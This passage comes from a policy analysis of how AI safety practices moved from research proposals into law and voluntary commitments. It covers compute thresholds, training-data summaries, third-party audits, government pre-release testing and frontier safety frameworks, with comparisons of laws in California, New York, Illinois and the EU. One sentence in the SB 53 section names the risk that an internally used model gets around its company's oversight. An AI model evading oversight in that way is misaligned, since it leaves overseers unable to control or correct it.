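It is also unclear how much of the EU's list came from model cards. Its items on data and intended tasks resemble those in model cards, but anyone documenting a model would probably think to include both. Annexes XI and XII share no errors or distinctive phrases with the 2018 paper that would suggest they drew on it.

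It is harder to establish whether any of these laws changed what companies publish than it was to establish the effect of seat belt laws. The largest developers were already publishing system cards before SB 53, so the practice did not begin because of the law. SB 53 does make the practice harder to abandon, and the Attorney General can bring a case against a large developer that launches a frontier model without publishing a system card or equivalent disclosures. California has no such requirement for results by group, the demand that mattered most to the model card's originators. The EU will require these results for stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027, under an annex that draws at least as much on the law on toys and machinery as on model cards.

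## Safeguards that law demanded first and safeguards that stalled

Researchers proposed the model card, companies adopted it, and legislators mentioned it in a statute years later. Several other safeguards have followed a different order. A US president ordered developers to report large training runs when none did so routinely, and California legislators repeatedly tried to require independent audits of AI before AI auditing was an established profession.

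### Reporting large training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a rule based on it can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

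In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used this measure. It required developers to report to the federal government any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, along with how they protected it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. Probably no model then on the market had reached that threshold. The promises that leading developers had made to the White House a few months earlier contained no such threshold.

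The idea of a compute threshold predated Biden's order. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed using records kept by computer chips to check whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed amount of compute. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper written partly by staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described a compute threshold as the simplest way to decide which models to regulate, and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. Biden's officials may have taken the number from that paper or reached it themselves, since it is a round figure somewhat above the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Either way, researchers were the originators, the White House was the first codifier, and the first adopters were developers that reported because the order required it.

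The duty to share test results lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), he counted the duty among Biden's "radical practices".

The computing threshold in Biden's order remained in use after the order ended. SB 1047 used it in 2024, and SB 53 defines a frontier model by a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it. Biden's order used the same phrase, so California's legislators probably copied it.

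California kept the threshold but changed its purpose. Under Biden's order, a developer that passed it had to report to the government. Under SB 53, a company that passes it becomes a "frontier developer" and must publish certain documents, which need not state how much compute it used. Illinois's law is a little closer to the original duty. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The EU's AI Act does require reporting. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold.

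A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, because more capable models then fall below it. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions, although only the legislature can change them. A bill introduced in December 2026 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the text (Mowshowitz, 2026).

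### Summaries of training data

Developers disclosed much more about their training data before legislators took an interest. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the datasets and the weight given to each, and the first LLaMA card did much the same. By March 2024 the practice had nearly disappeared among leading companies. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) criticised developers for releasing GPT-4, Llama 2, Gemini and Mistral Large without disclosing their training data, despite an apparent consensus in favour of openness since the datasheets paper of 2018.

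Open Future, which campaigns for openness in digital policy, concluded that developers of supposedly open models had no norm of describing their data. That may be slightly too strong for the industry as a whole. OpenAI offered an excuse for withholding details of GPT-4, which suggests some norm existed, though it was too weak to change what companies published.

Two laws have since brought back some of this disclosure. One is the AI Act, whose Article 53(1)(d) requires model providers, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

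California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the digest of SB 53, it requires anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it. The requirement has no compute threshold and applies to systems released since January 2022, including those launched before companies had to disclose this information. SB 53 omits the model card's sections on data, but AB 2013 requires some of the same information.

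Gebru and her co-authors created a usable form of dataset documentation, but their work was probably not the main reason for the EU's training data summary. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 that developers summarise their use of copyrighted training material, and the summary in the final Act is meant partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Rights holders were therefore important norm entrepreneurs, and they wanted something different from a datasheet. A novelist, for example, wants to know whether a company copied her books, and a list of web domains is more useful for that than for answering a datasheet's questions about purpose and harm.

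The laws revived an abandoned practice in a reduced form. This was easier for legislators than for a single company, because a company that discloses its sources voluntarily helps competitors that don't, while a general legal duty makes them all disclose.

### Independent audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders had few ways to check AI developers' claims about their systems. It recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits, which was closer to a research agenda than a finished proposal. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) went further, drawing on audits in other fields to discuss who should accredit auditors, how they should get access to systems, and what should happen after an audit finds a problem. Raji and colleagues have the stronger claim to have originated a workable scheme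 for AI audits, though accountants had worked out most of its elements long before.

California legislators tried to require audits well before an auditing scheme existed. Committee amendments to SB 1047 would have required third-party audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The audit clause that legislators cut from SB 53 would have given auditors access to any materials reasonably necessary and sent their findings to the Attorney General. Bills on AI in health care and on companion chatbots lost similar clauses, and Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill. California had still not enacted an audit requirement by July 2026, according to the same committee's *SB 813* (2026). New York's law also lost its audit clause, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party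 Oversight*.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations offered an explanation in a letter quoted in the SB 813 analysis. They called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures, no robust rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex work. In its analysis, the committee largely agreed that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. The associations had an obvious interest in this argument because it justified delay. The argument is also somewhat circular, since few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. Still, without an agreed standard, two auditors could inspect the same company and reach opposite conclusions, with no way to tell which was right.

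Some of the companies that the rules would bind came to support them. In March 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but argued that the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold. Qualified third parties would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared this to aviation regulation and wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed.

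Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Yearly audits start on 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its own premises.

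The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and disclosures, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit does not require anyone to test the model. A company that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it carefully could receive a clean report. Illinois's duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record under that duty to examine, although California already requires frameworks from the same companies.

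The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The public will therefore have to trust that the auditor judged the developer fairly and that the developer removed only what the law allows.

California addressed the trade associations' objection. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that create a system for AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 orders a state agency to establish a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that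 California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, but OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law creates a general duty for developers to hire an auditor.

Two further proposals would create such duties. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in California, which would place evaluators inside large developers. The state would assign them, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). State assignment would remove one weakness of the Illinois model, in which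 a company picks its own auditor and a strict auditor may lose a customer. It would not guarantee independence, however, because evaluators who spend months inside a company may grow too friendly with its staff.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Audits from 2028, as a committee proposed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Draft of SB 53, California | Yearly audits from 2030 | Deleted before passage |
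| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly audits of compliance | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Criteria and a register for auditors | Enacted; register due by 2029 |
| Great American AI Act, federal | Checks twice a year by licensed organisations | Discussion draft |
| AB 1, California | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Introduced on 7 December |

None of these measures yet requires a developer to undergo an audit. Six years after Brundage and colleagues made their recommendation, the only enacted requirement in the table is still more than a year from taking effect.

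### Government testing before release

Government testing of AI models began as voluntary cooperation. The United Kingdom founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and several leading companies agreed at that month's Bletchley summit to work with governments on testing their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements, though the law didn't require them to, that gave the institute's US counterpart access to major new models before and after release.

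Trump's administration later created its own arrangement through Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires national security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the agencies must also design a framework through which developers can choose to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in a leaked draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong forum post. The post called the secrecy "egregious" because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and could not learn how the system works.

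The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after it was signed the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply with such a ban. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

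Critics with different politics described the result in nearly the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and noted that the administration had reportedly finished it in early August but had not published it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar view in October.

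If they are right, a practice can bind companies without anyone having codified it. On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, the testing framework formally imposes no obligation, and outsiders cannot grade its precision because they cannot read it. But the government can use its powers under export-control law, which does bind companies, against a developer that releases a model the government dislikes. The threat comes from a law written for another purpose, as it does in California's suit against OpenAI.

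The two episodes provide stronger evidence that developers may need permission to release a model than that testing is compulsory. Neither shows the government punishing a company for refusing a test. The Fable episode may not even reflect a policy on testing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have acted less out of concern about the model than to continue a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of a government that prefers executive discretion to ordinary procedures.

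That discretion is the main difference from a codified duty. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which leave companies uncertain. A developer cannot know in advance what it must do or show afterwards that it did enough, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The arrangement may still lead every major developer to submit its models, and tests could find real dangers. But a future administration could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

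### Which came first

The four roles were filled as follows, with some uncertainty about government testing, which several researchers and officials discussed at about the same time:

| Safeguard | Originators | First adopters | Norm entrepreneurs | Codifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Shavit; Anderljung and colleagues | Developers reporting under Biden's order | The same researchers | White House, EU, US states |
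| Training-data summaries | Gebru and colleagues, for datasheets | Researchers and product teams | Copyright holders; Open Future | EU, California |
| Independent audits | Raji and colleagues, building on Brundage and colleagues | No clear case of a yearly compliance audit | Campaign groups; later Anthropic | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Government testing | Probably the UK government and researchers | UK and US institutes; OpenAI and Anthropic | The two governments | None in a public text |

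Government testing and training-data disclosure were practiced before they were required, though companies had largely stopped disclosing training data by the time legislators acted. Law came before practice for compute reporting and Illinois's audits. In all four cases, someone had proposed the safeguard before a government made it binding. These cases therefore fit the claim that proposals precede law, but not the stronger claim that practice does. The sample is small and includes only measures already known as safeguards, so it could easily miss a rule that a legislature invented without prior discussion.

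None of the four safeguards originated in a legislature. Even the register of auditors, California's most distinctive contribution, resembles the accreditation that Raji and colleagues discussed in 2022. Legislators mostly selected proposals, combined them and decided whom they should cover. They did originate some details, which can matter a good deal. Paying auditors regardless of the result, or having the state choose them, may affect an audit's honesty more than the original idea of requiring an audit.

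How early a law can require a safeguard seems to depend partly on what the safeguard involves. A developer can count its own training operations, so Biden's order could require developers to report the number immediately. An audit also needs competent outsiders and a standard for them to apply. Illinois gave the market about eighteen months to supply both, and California gave its own agency until 2029 to work out who is qualified.

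## Tipping points and cascades: frontier safety frameworks

Among AI safeguards, the frontier safety framework looks most like a norm that reached a tipping point. One company had published such a policy by September 2023, and twelve had by March 2025. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois then made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the EU's code of practice also calls for them. But the increase might only reflect companies meeting a deadline they had agreed to. Whether adoption meets the one-third rule from the norm life cycle also depends on whom we count.

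### How a framework works

The promises in a framework are conditional on the level at which a dangerous ability would become a serious threat. METR, a research organisation that tests models for such abilities, calls this level a capability threshold.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes capability thresholds from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. A higher threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs effective safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release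 it.

Companies use the same name for rather different documents. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, with little on catastrophes. Under a strict definition, which requires a framework to link dangerous capabilities to tests and protections, fewer than twelve may qualify.

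### From one policy to a joint promise

The idea for frontier safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, now called METR. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, so Anthropic is better described as the first adopter, though it worked out much of the detail. Anthropic would count as the originator under a strict test of who first published a usable text, because it published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals publicly explained the general approach.

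METR and Anthropic also became norm entrepreneurs. METR publishes sample frameworks for other companies to adapt and offers to help them write their own. Anthropic later drafted a model transparency law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, describes the draft as a recommendation to legislators.

That autumn, the UK government was preparing to host the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and its technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. The government also issued a guide to the practices it hoped to see, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", a broader name for what Anthropic had just done. Several companies published replies, though most did not yet have a full framework. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind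 in May 2024.

Days after Google DeepMind's announcement, at a second summit, held in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit, so the signatories may have helped to write the commitments.

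The UK government was arguably an early codifier. It put the practice in writing, set a deadline and made it easy to see which companies had not replied. By the Seoul summit, the practice had an agreed text with named signatories, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's expectation that a norm enters formal rules or organisations before it tips. A government's request is also harder to refuse than a research group's, because a government can legislate later.

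But a codifier has to bind someone, and the UK government could not fine or sue a company that ignored its request or broke the Seoul promise. On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, the request had no obligation and no delegation. The government was a norm entrepreneur with an unusually strong organizational platform. Its effect is harder to judge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within eight months of the request, but they might have done so anyway, since Anthropic, a close competitor, had already set the example.

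### Twelve frameworks and a pause

The number of frameworks grew slowly at first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that it more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, which implies that fewer than six companies had one when the year began. Most of that growth had happened by March, when METR's comparison listed twelve, the same number as in its December edition.

| Date | Step | Roles | Frameworks published |
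|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy; ARC Evals explains the approach | ARC Evals originator, Anthropic first adopter | 1 |
| October 2023 | UK government asks companies for their safety policies | UK government norm entrepreneur | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework | OpenAI adopter | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; companies sign the Seoul commitments | Google DeepMind adopter, UK and South Korean governments norm entrepreneurs | 3 |
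| By March 2025 | Other signatories publish around the deadline | Later adopters | 12 |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | EU codifier, through the AI Act | 12 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California codifier | 12 |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York codifier | 12 |
| July 2026 | SB 315 | Illinois codifier | No later full count |

Another group of researchers also found twelve frameworks to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each of them on 65 criteria.

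At least seven companies published frameworks within about three months, and no others did so in the following nine. This pattern fits a deadline better than a cascade. In the women's suffrage data, adoption continued for decades after the tipping point and reached countries where few people were campaigning for it. The companies that published in early 2025 had already promised to do so, and eight other signatories had still not fulfilled the same promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

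The pause could also mean that nearly every developer likely to adopt a framework had already done so. By March 2025 nearly every leading American developer had one, as did Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. This explanation works for the United States but not for China or France, where important developers had not published one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found little change in who had a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had none, and the institute's reviewers told Mistral to publish one. SB 53 had been in force since January, so the large developers in the group were by then no longer acting voluntarily, and the December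 2025 count is probably the last to measure purely voluntary adoption.

### What the EU and California made binding

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not explicitly require a frontier safety framework. Writing one is the first step for signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025.

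As METR quotes it, the chapter requires companies to sort each systemic risk into "measurable" tiers defined by a model's capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The main idea of the 2023 policies was to decide on protections before a model needed them. Capability tiers set in advance are distinctive, so the frameworks' influence on the code is clearer than the influence of model cards on the AI Act's annexes.

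Signatories also must not proceed with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. They give the framework to the AI Office but have to publish at most a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks. A company can therefore follow the code without appearing on METR's list.

California did nearly the opposite. Its legislature found that major developers had "voluntarily established" using and publishing frameworks as a best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework.

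According to the text of the law in AGORA, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the company's internal governance. Another subject is the risk from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

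Some of SB 53's requirements go further than the voluntary frameworks did. Three of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed had no capability thresholds, and large developers in California must now describe how they define theirs. But the thresholds need not be measurable, and the ten subjects a framework must cover do not include conditions for halting development or release. SB 53 therefore omits the strictest promise of the Seoul commitments, just as it omits the model card's results by group.

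A company that writes a stopping rule into the framework it publishes under SB 53 must obey the rule until it changes the framework, which gives careful developers a reason to consider what they include. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 while continuing to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was at version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*. A promise made only outside the SB 53 framework may be much harder for the Attorney General to enforce, although the law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

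### From California to New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the final deal dropped the ban. New York had therefore decided to legislate before SB 53 became law, even though its final text follows California's.

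Illinois followed in 2026, and MultiState found the definitions, requirements and enforcement of the three laws nearly identical. They still differ in some important ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with access to a state hotline |
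| Time to report most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Ban on local AI rules | Yes | Law is silent | Yes |

The comparison of whistleblower protection and local rules comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the 72-hour figure for New York comes from CSIS.

In an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to fix particular tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to let developers choose how much risk to accept. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is true of the state laws, under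 which a company can comply by faithfully following a weak framework. The objection applies less to the EU, where the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set", because New York added an oversight office and Illinois added audits. The shared wording is strong evidence of copying, but New York's change of course suggests bargaining more than a plan. Companies certainly encouraged legislators to make the later laws resemble the earlier ones. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges states to pass harmonised laws that Congress could then build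 on, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

In December 2025, a federal executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In the norm cascades Finnemore and Sikkink describe, the most powerful governments usually press slower ones to adopt a norm. Illinois, however, adopted this norm after the federal government had threatened to punish states for doing so, which suggests that its legislators had their own reasons.

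### A third of what?

Finnemore and Sikkink based their one-third rule on very few cases, all involving states. Applying it to companies is a stretch, but it shows how easily the answer changes.

| Population | Adopters | Total | Share | Above a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul commitments | 12 | 20 | 60% | Yes |
| Developers graded by the Future of Life Institute | 5 | 9 | 56% | Yes |
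| Both lists combined | 12 | 22 | 55% | Yes |
| Chinese developers graded by the institute | 0 | 3 | 0% | No |
| US states with a framework law | 3 | 50 | 6% | No |
| Countries bound by the AI Act | 27 | 193 | 14% | No |

The Seoul signatories are the easiest group to count but the least informative. All twenty had promised to publish a framework, so their 60% measures how many kept that promise and cannot show that the practice spread to companies that had made no such promise. The strict definition gives a lower figure, since only nine of the twenty (45%) had published a framework with capability thresholds, and eight (40%) had stated when they would halt development. Both shares still pass the one-third mark.

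We would prefer to count all frontier developers, but there is no agreed list of them. Combining the signatories with the institute's nine developers adds only Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and both lists include only companies that someone already thought important. The twelve adopters make up at least a third of frontier developers if there are no more than 36 in total. If there were 40, the share would be 30% and the verdict would change. California's computing threshold does not settle the question, because outsiders cannot be sure how many companies have passed it.

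A third of US states would be 17, and only California, New York and Illinois have enacted framework laws. Pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would bring the total to five. Elizabeth Dole's rule on seat belts counted the population covered by state laws instead of the number of states. By that measure the three states do better, with about 21% of Americans, but still fall short. States have enacted about 150 AI laws, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count, but the three framework laws are only 2% of them.

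A federal law could make the number of states with their own framework laws meaningless. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties nationwide and restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it, the count might stay close to three even though similar duties would apply in all fifty states.

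The 27 members of the EU are the clearest examples of countries with a binding duty, but a third of the United Nations' 193 members would be 65. A few more countries with comparable laws would not close that gap. The 27 also took on the duty through one decision in Brussels, so they hardly count as 27 separate adoptions.

So the practice has tipped among the companies that attended a few summits, but has not come close among governments. Ramirez and his co-authors looked beyond the share of adopters for a change in why countries adopted women's suffrage. The equivalent evidence here would be companies publishing frameworks because everyone expected it of a serious developer, even though they had signed nothing and no law covered them. METR's lists contain no clear example of this.

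### Critical developers and jurisdictions

Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition is that critical actors, those whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose, must adopt the norm. We can use that purpose to identify them in advance. Frameworks are meant to prevent a model from contributing to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, so a developer is critical if its models alone could make such a catastrophe possible.

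This condition is much harder to meet than the one for land mines. Each country that gave up mines made some fields safer, even if its neighbours kept theirs, but a single developer that releases a dangerous model without protections can undo the caution of all the others. As more companies learn to build such models, each of them becomes critical, so adoption by 60% or even 90% of them is little reassurance. Partial adoption still helps, because fewer companies are likely to release a dangerous model unprotected and the careful ones gain time to develop defences.

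Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index*, were also the first three to publish frameworks. If these companies build the most capable models and so reach new dangers first, then the critical developers adopted early. The companies that follow them are the weak point. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download many of their models, and no company can recall a model once thousands of people have a copy. A developer that is a year behind but releases its models this way may matter more than a frontier developer that can cut off users' access.

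A company without a published framework may still have safeguards. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of the three Chinese developers largely to China's regulations, not to leadership by the companies. Its reviewers call this deference to the government "complete passivity" on the gravest risks. Someone who trusted the regulator more might see it as ordinary compliance. Counting frameworks measures the spread of only one form of safeguard, and Chinese developers may be subject to another.

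A jurisdiction is critical if it can bind critical developers. California is the obvious example, because several leading companies have their headquarters there and none can easily give up Californian customers. Anyone can read a framework that California requires a company to publish, so a second state adds little by requiring the same document, though Illinois adds audits and New York adds a shorter reporting deadline. The EU is also critical, because its market is too large for most developers to leave. China is the most important jurisdiction without a comparable duty to publish, and adding more US states cannot make up for that.

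### A cascade of declarations

Formal statements about AI safety have spread further than frontier safety frameworks have. The philosopher Floridi, whom Pakpahan and Ermansyah counted among the Rome Call's norm entrepreneurs, traced this spread in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). That account runs from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed in November 2023, to the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted in February 2026. If nearly all of the 88 are countries, the share of the world's states endorsing such a statement rose from about 15% to about 45%, passing the one-third mark.

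But they did not all endorse the same norm. CSIS notes that the summits shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, and that the organisers renamed the summits to match. The New Delhi text promotes inclusive, human-centred AI development. More governments may have signed it partly because it committed them to less on safety.

Floridi argues that such statements can do harm. He compares them to money, which loses value when a central bank prints more of it while the economy produces no more goods. Each new declaration without enforcement, he thinks, has less power to change what anyone does. The first may set an agenda and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, people conclude that the declarations have no consequences. Floridi calls this the "crying wolf" effect. He adds that the appearance of protection can reduce political pressure for real rules,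 which leaves the people most exposed to AI's harms worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

This reverses the usual reading of the norm life cycle, in which each new endorsement strengthens a norm. Floridi mentions Finnemore and Sikkink but is interested in how norms lose their force.

Floridi does not reject all non-binding rules. "Iterative" soft law prepares the way for binding law, as decades of voluntary data protection principles did for the EU's privacy regulation. "Substitutive" soft law takes the place of enforcement. He suggests four signs that a text is iterative:

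- It has an expiry date or a procedure for review.
- It prepares for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

Floridi judges the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations to be mostly substitutive. By "Seoul" he means the statement that ministers signed there. The commitments companies made at the same summit do better on his test, because they named the responsible companies and set a date for publishing a framework, which is a form of reporting. They had no timetable for a law, yet within sixteen months California's legislators cited the voluntary frameworks as their starting point and made them compulsory.

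That sequence fits poorly with Floridi's claim that all four signs are necessary. He also writes that his argument would be disproved if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The voluntary Seoul commitments probably did help to produce binding rules, but those rules came from a US state, and his main subject is agreements between governments. His own evidence is also limited, because he classifies declarations and explains why they should lose their force but does not measure whether companies or officials took the later ones less seriously.

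The two accounts may both be right about different texts. Anyone can check who has kept a promise to publish a particular document by a particular date, which is why METR could name the eight signatories that had not fully done so. A promise to cooperate on inclusive AI can't be checked in this way. The newest company pledge, the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", will be a further test. The White House and several leading developers released it in October 2026, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Like the Seoul commitments, it names identifiable companies, but a move towards self-regulation is a move away from the binding instrument that Floridi looks for.

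## Other explanations of why safety practices spread

Finnemore and Sikkink developed the norm life cycle to explain the behavior of states, whose leaders care how other governments see them. AI developers are companies that compete for customers and investment, so a developer that spends months on safety tests may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that publish safety frameworks anyway may have come to believe in them, but they may also be expecting a law, copying a successful rival or hoping to raise other companies' costs.

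### Companies and states

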